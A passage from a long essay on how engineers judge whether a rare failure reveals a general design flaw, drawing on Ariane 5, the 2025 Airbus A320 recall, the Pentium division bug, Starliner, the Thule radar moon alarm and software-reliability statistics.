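The alignment software converted some values from floating-point numbers, which can be very large, to integers with a fixed maximum. A value above the maximum would cause an exception, a signal that the processor could not complete an operation. The engineers analysed this risk and found seven variables that could cause an exception. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

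One of the three was the horizontal bias, BH, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds could not take BH beyond the limit. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as quickly. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the reference system. The board also found no direct justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, which made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to notice.

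The failure itself took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, BH exceeded the limit in the spare unit, and its processor shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which treated it as flight data.
4. The main computer turned the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
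5. At 39 seconds the rocket, now turning sharply, broke up in the airstream, which set off its self-destruct system.

The rocket could have survived an excessive value of BH. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, which the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board attributes to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a part has broken, the unit's output may be worthless and the spare is probably fine, so it makes sense to shut the unit down and switch to the spare. In this case nothing had broken, and the rule turned off "two still healthy critical units" that could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

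The board objected to the general view behind the rule, that software is correct until it is shown to be at fault. It recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct. This resembles Yudkowsky's position, but it lets engineers rely on good current practice rather than requiring them to prove that the system is safe in every conceivable situation.

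The accident meets premise 2 as clearly as the Zune does. After the flight, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory. A similar test on the ground, with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation, would have exposed the failure before launch. But following a decision in 1992, the overall simulations used a software model in place of the real reference systems.

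Unlike Deep Impact, the Ariane case includes a record of engineers who recognized a possible failure but did not protect against it because they thought the trigger would not occur. They were right about Ariane 4, but the trigger would have occurred on any similar flight of Ariane 5. The case is weak evidence of how often such judgments are wrong, because inquiry boards do not investigate unprotected variables that never cause trouble. The board attributes no problems to the other two unprotected variables on Ariane 5.

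The case also complicates the advice to take rare scenarios seriously, because the code that stopped both computers was there to handle one, a late halt in the countdown. The board's first recommendation was to switch the alignment off after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it.

### The Airbus recall

In the largest recent case, unlike those of the Zune and Ariane, the trigger seems to have been a matter of chance.

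On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, was cruising in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and levelled the aircraft after about five seconds. NTSB Reports (2025), a search site for US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, lists a height loss of about 100 feet and minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. For *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, Wise (2026) interviewed a passenger who saw a service cart pin one of the attendants to the ceiling.

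Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue traced the dive to the second one and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. But Wise reports that the manufacturer examined the computers and found no physical damage.

*Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, describes how Airbus reached its diagnosis by elimination. The company tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components, and ruled out everything except a particle striking a chip and flipping a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation", but the SIDC article notes that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. Direct confirmation may be impossible. Such particles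 leave no trace, the physicist Matthew Owens told the BBC in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*

The vulnerability affected only one type of computer, the ELAC B, running one version of its software, L104, according to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines on 28 November. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not vulnerable. Airlines had to restore the previous version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. This took about three hours per aircraft. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family in service, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change. L104 was itself a safety improvement that Airbus had developed to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, AeroMorning reports.

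Within a month, the regulators had generalized from one event to the whole design. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) states that the unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design. It gives no estimate of how often a particle might cause another dive. The worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The remedy was cheap, at an estimated $255 in labor for each of about 550 US aircraft, though the FAA had no figure for parts. Because a proven earlier version was available, the regulators had a much easier decision than the shuttle's managers, who would have had to alter the clocks on every flight.

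The findings are still provisional. The NTSB's preliminary report, released in January 2026, lists a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. Wise writes that engineers found no flaw in the design, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's wording and with Wise's own later statement that the L104 software had failed to catch the fault. In July 2026 EASA, the European regulator, replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which kept the original requirements but accepted other unaffected versions besides L103+. The directive still described the ELAC malfunction as only a possible contributing factor, but a separate EASA notice refers more definitely to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". The NTSB had not published a final report when Wise's article appeared in August.

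### Which part was chance?

If Airbus is right, the particle's arrival time, the aircraft it hit and the bit it flipped were all matters of chance. Engineers can estimate how often bits flip, but the rate varies. On 11 and 12 November, while airlines were still flying with L104, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, according to the SIDC article. An estimate based on quiet days would have been far too low during that storm.

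The aircraft's response to the flip depended on its design. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that flips are quite common at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems cope with them. Several computers can perform the same calculation and outvote the one that disagrees. Because a particle hits only one computer, a spare with identical software is useful here, unlike on Ariane. On flight 1230, Wise reports, the other ELAC took over only after the aircraft had begun to dive.

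Software can provide a further defense. Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, where the program kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the error and restore the value from the others. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that had too little such protection and that the other computer did not cross-check. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) could not see how new software would make a computer more vulnerable unless it removed protection that an earlier version had. Airbus told the BBC that its remedy works by "rapid refreshing of the corrupted parameter" before the bad value can affect the controls. Either suggestion is compatible with that description, and Airbus had released no further details by May 2026, when Daniels wrote.

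The event does not fit either of the two classes in IEC 61508 perfectly. Nothing in the chip had degraded, so the flip was not a random hardware failure as literally defined. The dive fits the definition of a systematic failure fairly well if the diagnosis is correct. The same flip at the same point in the program should produce the same dive in any aircraft with that hardware and software, and changing the software removes the problem.

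Whether the case meets premise 2 therefore depends on how one describes S. The dive was unpredictable if S is an ordinary flight from Cancún to Newark, but it was bound to happen if S is a flight on which a particle flips that particular bit at that moment.

Whether a predictable failure is a design fault depends on premise 1, which states what the system must never do. Predictability alone is not enough, because the second description would make almost any failure predictable. Every aircraft will crash if enough of its parts break at once, and nobody would call that a design fault. Aircraft designers have known about flipped bits for many years, and Daniels lists official guidance on them from American and European regulators. A flight computer has to survive a single flip, so a dive after one flip counts against the design. Simultaneous flips in several independent computers might make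 a dive just as certain, but the FAA would let the manufacturer argue that the combination was improbable enough to accept.

An earlier accident, whose investigation was completed, had the same mixture of causes. In October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, dived over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to the SIDC article, Australian investigators thought it extremely unlikely that a flipped bit was involved. They found that one of three units supplying flight data had intermittently produced false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. The flight computers could cope with most of these, but two false spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made them push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. Nobody could have predicted when the unit would produce two spikes with that spacing. Once it did, the dive followed from the way Airbus had written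 the software, which Airbus then rewrote.

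## How far a flaw reaches beyond the case that exposed it

After flight 1230, regulators extended a finding about one aircraft to thousands of others. That was fairly safe because the others had the same computer and software. Premise 3 is a stronger claim, that whatever made the system fail in S could also make it fail in situations unlike S. People who call a flaw "general" in this way can mean at least three different things.

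People who call a flaw general may mean that the fault has *other triggers*, as the Zune's did in every leap year. They may mean that the designers *repeated the mistake* in other parts of the system, which the Zune's programmers apparently did not do. Or they may mean that a *weak process* lets such mistakes, whatever their form, reach the finished product.

These claims need different evidence. An engineer can find other triggers by studying the faulty part, but has to search the rest of the system to learn whether the same mistake was made there. To judge the process, someone must find out who checked what, and how.

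### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a faster method of division. The chip did long division in base 4. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up a digit in a table, then multiplied the divisor by that digit and subtracted the result from the remainder. The digit could be anything from −2 to 2, so later digits could correct a guess that was slightly too high. A similar decimal divider could produce 29 as a 3 followed by a −1, because 30 − 1 is 29. But later digits could not correct the error if the table held a 0 where it should have held a 2.

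The table had 2,048 cells. Intel put zeros in the many cells that no division should ever reach, but five cells that a division could reach also held 0 instead of 2.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed the result in October 1994 while working on prime numbers. Three different Pentiums gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Intel's testers had found the fault a few months earlier. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* showed owners how to test for it by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the answer by 3,145,727. This should return the original number, but a faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. It made the same error every time, so the case meets premise 2.

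The Pentium flaw also had many other triggers. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, counted 1,738 failing pairs in the shortest number format alone, out of about 70 trillion. Each pair stands for many, because doubling or halving either number makes no difference to whether the division fails. The divisors that can trigger the flaw lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or just below those numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two, whether or not the numbers being divided are prime.

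Whether Intel had made a deeper mistake depended on why the cells were empty. Intel said a script had dropped a few entries while copying the table into the chip's design. This reassured some engineers, including Mike Schmit, who wrote software for Intel's processors. He told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the flaw "wasn't a conceptual design error" and did not change his confidence in the company.

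Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, reached a different diagnosis by reading the table off the chip under a microscope. Sixteen cells were wrong, not five, all along one edge of the region that should have held 2s. The Pentium looked up each digit using a slightly rounded-down remainder, so the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by one cell to compensate. Intel also lowered the topmost boundary, which should have stayed where it was, and this left the 16 cells outside the region. Eleven of them caused no errors because unrelated choices elsewhere in the table happened to keep any division from reaching them.

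The pattern of the missing cells is strong evidence for Shirriff's explanation, and if he is right, the error was conceptual after all. Pratt had suspected the same misapplied rule in 1995. But Pratt also found that the other boundaries must have been correct, because moving any of them would have produced errors that the Pentium did not make. So the designers had not repeated the mistake at the other boundaries, even though the fault had a great many triggers.

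The weakness in Intel's checking was not specific to division, so it could matter elsewhere. The Pentium had a built-in test of the table, but the test compared the contents with the values Intel had intended, which were already wrong. Pratt adds that engineers who try to exercise every reachable part of a design will not write tests for a part they mistakenly believe is unreachable. Random tests have a better chance of hitting it.

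Shirriff found that Intel's repair put a 2 in all the cells that had been unused, so there is no longer a boundary that could be misplaced. The repair also made the circuit about a third smaller.

### Once in 27,000 years, or once in 24 days

Intel and IBM published very different estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer. IBM (1994) set out the arithmetic behind both.

| | Intel | IBM |
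|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

(Dividing 9 billion by 1,000 a day actually gives a little under 25,000 years, but the difference is trivial here.)

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM objected that people don't divide by random patterns. A computer stores 4.1 and 1.1 approximately in binary, so subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 gives slightly less than 3, where the dangerous divisors are. In IBM's experiments with simple decimal arithmetic, between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250 of the results were dangerous divisors. IBM took 1 in 1,000 as typical and multiplied it by a 1 in 100,000 chance that the number being divided would trigger the error with such a divisor.

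That argument accounts for a factor of only 90. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, mostly because they assume different numbers of divisions. IBM assumed 15 minutes a day of continuous calculation at almost 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap called this fallacious, because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and a division that was right the first time will be right again. IBM's estimate would require 4.2 million different divisions a day. Gwennap also pointed out that IBM sold a competing processor.

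The figure of 1 in 9 billion seems right to me for random numbers, but Pratt's experiments show that we can infer little from it about other numbers.

 

On a Pentium with the division bug, Pratt started with the number 1, combined the results of random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and got a division error every few minutes. With small whole numbers reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. Edelman (1997) thought evaluating the risk to Pentium users might well be infeasible.

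The fault was the same in all these calculations, but the failure rate varied by a factor of more than 20 million. A failure rate therefore depends on both the fault and the inputs. If we know only that failures are rare in one kind of use, we know little about how much their cause affects other uses.

### Starliner's second fault

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and first sent it into orbit, without a crew, in December 2019. The capsule was meant to copy the time from its rocket during the final part of the countdown, after the rocket had set its clock. A coding error made it copy the time too early, which left its clock wrong by 11 hours, according to SpaceNews. After separating from the rocket, Starliner did not fire its engines when it should have, and it used so much propellant that it could not dock with the station.

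This trigger was not rare, since every launch has a countdown. The case is useful because Boeing and NASA then reviewed the software for other phases of the flight while the capsule was still in orbit. According to NASA, they found a second error in the sequence that separates the crew's capsule from the service module, the cylinder behind it that holds thrusters and fuel. The software mapped the module's thruster valves incorrectly. After separation, the module could have struck the capsule and sent it tumbling or damaged its heat shield. Controllers corrected the error hours before landing. Jim Chilton, a Boeing senior vice president, conceded that the company would not have found the second problem without the first, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

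Reading a clock too early and mislabeling valves are different mistakes, but Boeing's checks missed both. That pointed to a weak process, which the investigators followed up. Their final list had 80 recommendations, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). Only seven were for changes to the capsule's software, while 21 concerned testing and simulation and 35 concerned processes and operations. Boeing had not run an end-to-end test before the flight, and the investigators wanted one before every future flight.

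A second fault is not always evidence of a weak process, since any large program probably contains some faults and a hard enough search will find one. To judge the process, we would need to know what the same search would have found in a well-made spacecraft. The evidence against Boeing was stronger because a hurried review during a two-day flight found an error that could have destroyed the capsule, in a manoeuvre that every mission has to perform.

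A correct diagnosis of a weak process does not show where the next failure will occur. Ten of Starliner's thrusters also failed in 2019. The clock error seemed to explain this, since it had made them fire far too much, and the review concentrated on the two software errors and a radio problem. But three thrusters failed on the next flight, in 2022, when the clock was right. In June 2024, five failed as Starliner approached the station with two astronauts aboard, and for a time it could not move forward, according to The Space Review. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked.

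In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in February 2026 that the earlier investigations "often stopped at the proximate (direct) cause". Some had also got that cause wrong. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that the new investigation blamed NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's poor systems engineering and a NASA culture that put the company's success ahead of technical rigor. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) reports that by September, Boeing had traced the thruster trouble to corrosion and planned to flush out the propellant that caused it. Checking the clock software would not have revealed the corrosion.

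### The moon over Greenland

In the autumn of 1960, a new American radar station at Thule in Greenland detected the moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Most accounts give the date as 5 October, but Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, put it a month earlier. They write that an Air Force captain at Thule asked for time to check the radar, switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and worked out that the echoes came from the moon.

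A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 4,800 kilometres away, the range the system had to cover, returns in about three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent more pulses, so the moon's echo could look like an echo of a newer pulse from something much closer. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* says the reflections looked exactly like those from missiles.

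*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician who worked at Thule, gives a different explanation, in which the angles and speeds did not fit a real attack but there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computers. How general the flaw was depends on which explanation is right. Only a very large and distant object could trigger a timing fault, and the moon may have been the only one that mattered. If the fault was in handling too many echoes, anything else that produced a flood of them might have done the same. Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design the system, studied whether meteors and the aurora would cause false alarms.

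The repairs differed in scope too. RCA, the contractor, proposed a test of each object's apparent orbit, which would have removed most, but not all, of the false alarms caused by the moon. A member of a Lincoln Laboratory team suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver would always be tuned to a different frequency by the time an echo returned from the moon. Stone and Banner report that this ended the problem, though McManus credits RCA's engineers with the device.

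Neither repair dealt with the designers' failure to think of moonrise, which happens every day. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, stresses that nobody found the problem until the system was in use, and mentions later false alarms caused by a training tape in 1979 and faulty computer chips in 1980. These later alarms had nothing to do with the moon. They support a general worry about complex warning systems, but they are poor evidence that the radar's designers were unusually careless.

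Brian Cantwell Smith used the incident to show the limits of *program verification*, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Engineers who forget the moon when they write the program will probably also forget it when they write the specification. A proof would then show only that the program meets a specification that omits the moon.

*The Moonrise Problem*, an online essay that starts from Cantwell Smith's paper, accepts this but argues that a warning system could in principle handle such cases without its designers listing them. The proposal has four parts:

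1. Train a machine-learning system to predict many kinds of real data, such as radar readings, satellite images and newspaper reports. The essay assumes that it will predict well even in unfamiliar situations.
2. Do not train it on invented examples of nuclear war, because the people who invent them will leave out the moon again.
3. Look inside the system for whatever it already uses to represent the start of a nuclear war, and base the alarm on that.
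4. Prove that this representation tracks a real pattern in the world, and that a wide range of good predictors, ideally including the human brain, would represent the pattern in much the same way.

The way officers assessed the 1960 alarm gives the idea some support. By Cantwell Smith's account, they doubted the alarm because international tension was fairly low, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They knew enough about the world to see that an attack made no sense, so they did not need a rule about the moon.

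But the essay's first assumption, that the system predicts well in unfamiliar situations, already includes much of what the essay needs to show. The assumption is justified partly on the grounds that a system without this ability is probably not very dangerous yet. That is hard to accept for a nuclear warning system, where the danger is poor prediction in an unfamiliar situation. The essay acknowledges other limits. The training method does not exist, the list of properties may be incomplete, and the human concept of starting a nuclear war might stop fitting events, in which case the system should call in a person.

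### A bug that stayed local

The Pentium had another famous bug that seems to have been confined to the case that exposed it. In 1997, users learned that one invalid instruction, whose code begins with the bytes F0 0F, would freeze the processor until someone restarted it. A valid version of the instruction exchanges a value with a location in memory. The invalid version named a storage slot inside the processor instead, which left the connection to memory locked. Operating system makers solved the problem with an update, so nobody had to replace a chip.

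Shirriff describes no other instruction with the same effect, so this fault had one narrow trigger and no known related faults. That conclusion is less certain than the one about the division table. The bug looks local because nobody has found related faults since 1997, but the faulty code itself hasn't been published by anyone outside Intel. Shirriff presumes that the error is in the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level program, and considers that too complex to analyse.

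Two bugs may be ordinary for a chip with three million transistors, so these two don't establish that Intel's process was weak. Intel's 1995 list of known errors in the Pentium already had 21 entries, and Shirriff remarks that processors have many more bugs than people might expect.

### How the failure came to light

Investigators often have to judge how broad a fault is before they understand it. How they found the failure can help them judge, and they can calculate how much it helps.

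Suppose an engineer thinks a system's fault has a 10 per cent chance of being broad, causing failures in 1 in 1,000 scenarios, and a 90 per cent chance of being narrow, causing failures in 1 in a million. The engineer tests 1,000 scenarios chosen at random, and at least one fails.

- If the fault is broad, the chance of this result is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.632.
- If the fault is narrow, the chance is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.001.

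Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies each figure by the engineer's starting probability for that kind of fault. That gives 0.1 × 0.632 = 0.0632 for a broad fault and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for a narrow one. The probability that the fault is broad is then 0.0632 ÷ (0.0632 + 0.0009), or about 99 per cent. An engineer who started at 1 per cent would still reach about 86 per cent.

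Now suppose the engineer reads the code and works backwards to an input that makes it fail. If this search would have found a failure whether the fault was broad or narrow, the chance of finding one is 1 in both cases. The calculation becomes 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), so the probability stays at 10 per cent. The failure is still real, but finding it this way gives no evidence about how often the code fails.

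Most searches fall in between. If a directed search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a broad fault and a 30 per cent chance of finding a narrow one, success would raise the probability that the fault is broad from 10 to 25 per cent. Tests that stage a situation to bring out bad behaviour in an AI model are directed searches of this kind.

The Pentium's best-known failure also came from a directed search. Tim Coe, an engineer who designed similar circuits, built a model of the Pentium's divider and used it to find much larger errors than Nicely's, including one when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Anyone could reproduce that error on a faulty machine, and Shirriff cites a Pentium engineer who suggested that this was why the public was so angry. But the example was not evidence that ordinary users would often get wrong answers.

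Frequency doesn't settle premise 3 either. The Pentium's fault was extremely narrow on random numbers by the standards of the calculation, yet a single misplaced boundary caused thousands of different failures. A fault can also be frequent but local. If the prankster's instruction crashed the space probe whenever the last three digits of its clock were zeros, the probe would fail at one reading in 1,000, but deleting the instruction would still fix the fault completely. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the mechanism.

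### Questions for an investigator

1. **Would the same search have found a failure anyway?** If so, the discovery is no guide to how often the system fails.
2. **Can anyone describe the cause without mentioning the scenario?** "The top boundary is one cell too low" describes the Pentium's fault without any reference to Nicely's number. If the best available description is "it freezes on this instruction", either the fault is local or the diagnosis is unfinished.
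3. **Does the explanation predict failures that nobody has seen?** Coe started from 23 failing divisions that Andreas Kaiser had collected, and his model led him to new ones. An explanation that fits only the original failure has not passed any such test.
4. **Where else did the designers rely on the same rule or assumption?** On Ariane 5, this question would have led to the other two unprotected variables.
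5. **Which check should have caught the fault, and what else depended on that check?** For Starliner, a missing end-to-end test left every phase of the flight in doubt, including phases in which nothing had yet gone wrong.
6. **After the repair, do similar cases still fail?** RCA's proposed test would have let some echoes from the moon through, a sign that it did not remove the cause.

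## When a rare failure can be left alone

An investigator can conclude that a fault has a general cause and still advise the owners to leave it in place. That advice contradicts premise 4, that removing the cause is wiser than relying on an estimate that S will not occur. The best support for the advice comes from engineers who measured how much trouble faults in commercial software caused.

### Most faults hardly ever cause a failure

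All but the most trivial programs have far more possible combinations of inputs than anyone could test. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, therefore recommend choosing tests at random, in proportion to how often users will supply each input. They call the list of inputs with their relative frequencies the program's *operational profile*.

Suppose 5 per cent of the transactions at a cash machine are deposits. A fault that spoils one deposit in 1,000 then spoils one transaction in 20,000. At a branch where shopkeepers pay in their takings and half the transactions are deposits, the same fault spoils one in 2,000.

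Musa and Ackerman also use failure rates to decide when to stop testing. Each further improvement takes more testing than the last, but failures after delivery cost money too. They suggest aiming for the failure rate that minimizes the total cost of testing and failures, and that rate will normally be above zero.

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of IBM software that gave this approach strong support. He had examined the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, sort the faults by how long a user would have to wait, on average, to run into each one. These are the averages for the nine products:

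| Average time between failures | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

One fault from the bottom row causes more failures than 3,000 faults from the top row combined. The pattern hardly varied between products, and the rarest class held 31 to 34 per cent of the faults in each. People presumably learned of these rare faults only because so many customers ran the same programs. If a failure happens once in 5,000 years at one site, it will happen about once a year across 5,000 sites.

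The top two rows contain 61.6 per cent of the faults but account for only 2.9 per cent of the failures. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) point out in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* that removing all of these faults would make no perceptible difference to the failure rate. But each failure counts equally in these figures. If the faults in the top two rows destroyed data and the others misprinted a heading, the top two rows could still account for most of the harm.

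### Repairs that introduce faults

Adams studied whether customers should install a repair before the fault affected them, which he called preventive service, or wait until it did. He found that most of the benefit of preventive service came from repairing a few faults that caused frequent failures, and these were discovered early in a product's life. For most faults discovered after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait.

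One reason to leave a rare failure alone is that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) calls this common, and a report from the National Academies gives it as the main reason software under development does not improve steadily.

Reports of Adams's findings on this point are hard to reconcile. According to Cobb and Mills, he traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. But Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, cite him for a model in which each repair removes 0.85 of a fault on average. If the missing 0.15 is due to new faults, only about 15 per cent of all faults would come from repairs. Both reports could be true if the new faults caused failures much more often than the old ones, which is possible because years of use had already exposed the worst of the old faults.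 Cobb and Mills were also promoting a development method that eliminates debugging, so they had a reason to stress the damage debugging does.

Even the lower figure supports Adams's advice. A fault chosen at random from the table causes a failure about once in 118 years of use, because the few faults in the bottom rows raise the average rate. That is 42 times the rate of a fault in the top row. If more than one repair in 42 introduces such an average fault, repairing the top-row faults will make the product less reliable. If 15 per cent of repairs do so, customers would be better off keeping any fault that causes a failure less than about once in 800 years.

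This calculation assumes that new faults resemble the old ones. It also leaves out how quickly people will notice a new fault that causes frequent failures. A supplier might withdraw a bad repair within weeks. Better testing of repairs would also change the result.

Repairing safety-critical software is also risky. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe the possible harm from a bad repair as "unbounded". The owners would have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair before they could be confident that it was at least as reliable as the old one. Until then, they would have given up a program with a long record for one with hardly any.

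None of this excuses writing the faults in the first place. Cobb and Mills, who did much to publicize Adams's figures, call it a myth that software failures are unavoidable. They cite the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which had 63,000 lines of code, millions of users, and no reported failures after more than six years.

### Weighing the failure against the repair

The case for tolerance amounts to a simple comparison. The owners should leave a fault alone if

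N × p × L < C + q × D

The left side is the expected loss from keeping the fault. N is the number of times people will use the system, counting every copy, p is the probability that the fault causes a failure in one use, and L is the loss from each failure. On the right side, C is the cost of making and distributing the repair, q is the probability that the repair introduces a new fault, and D is the damage the new fault would do before anyone corrected it.

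Suppose that 10,000 customers will run a program for another five years, and that a known fault causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use. Over those 50,000 years of use, the supplier can expect ten failures, which would cost $10,000 at $1,000 each. Repairing the fault would cost $20,000 and have a 1 in 20 chance of introducing a new fault that causes 1,000 failures, also at $1,000 each, before the supplier withdraws the repair. That risk adds an expected $50,000, so the expected cost of the repair is $70,000, compared with $10,000 for leaving the fault alone.

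Making every failure more expensive does not necessarily change the result. If each failure cost $100,000, keeping the old fault would cost $1 million, but the expected cost of a bad repair would rise to $5 million. The repair becomes worthwhile if the old failure is much worse than anything the repair is likely to cause, or if the supplier can test the repair well enough to make q very small.

Mills and colleagues say that the cost of a failure must include the indirect costs to users, which may be much larger than the cost of the repair. A supplier that counts only its own expenses when deciding whether to repair a fault will leave too many faults in place.

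A general flaw makes p harder to estimate, because the comparison requires the probability that the flaw causes a failure in any scenario. The Pentium's division fault had thousands of triggers, so the probability of meeting Nicely's particular number would have been far too low a value for p. The owners can estimate p only after they have answered the question behind premise 3.

### How much a clean record can prove

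People often estimate p from the absence of failures. If a system has the same probability p of failing in each use, and the uses are independent, it will get through n uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the engineers can therefore say only that the system probably fails fewer than three times per 1,000 uses.

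A loose limit on the failure rate can be good enough. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was originally required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood recounts that when people doubted this could be demonstrated, an analysis of the whole reactor's safety showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. By the 3/n rule, the change reduced the number of failure-free trials needed from 30,000 to 3,000.

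For the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic conditions, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single computer about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that if a system just met this target, testers would wait on average more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

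Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. Someone who starts with strong confidence in the program can reach a higher figure, such as a better-than-even chance of running for a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, but nearly all of that figure will come from the prior confidence.

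Extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves as engineers remove its faults would also take too long, at least for the six programs Butler and Finelli studied from an earlier experiment. The first program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after six. If the trend continued, it would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

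Testing tends to find the most troublesome faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that its developers tested and repaired through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. So a manufacturer who says its software will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours must be relying mainly on something other than test results.

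These limits apply to rates inferred from a record, whereas Yudkowsky's engineers can look up the date of the next alignment. But they can't use that date to estimate the risk from any other faults the same cause may have produced.

### When the conditions change

The 3/n rule also assumes that future uses will be like past ones. The Zune's clean record before its freeze, however long, did not meet that condition because it did not include the 366th day of a year.

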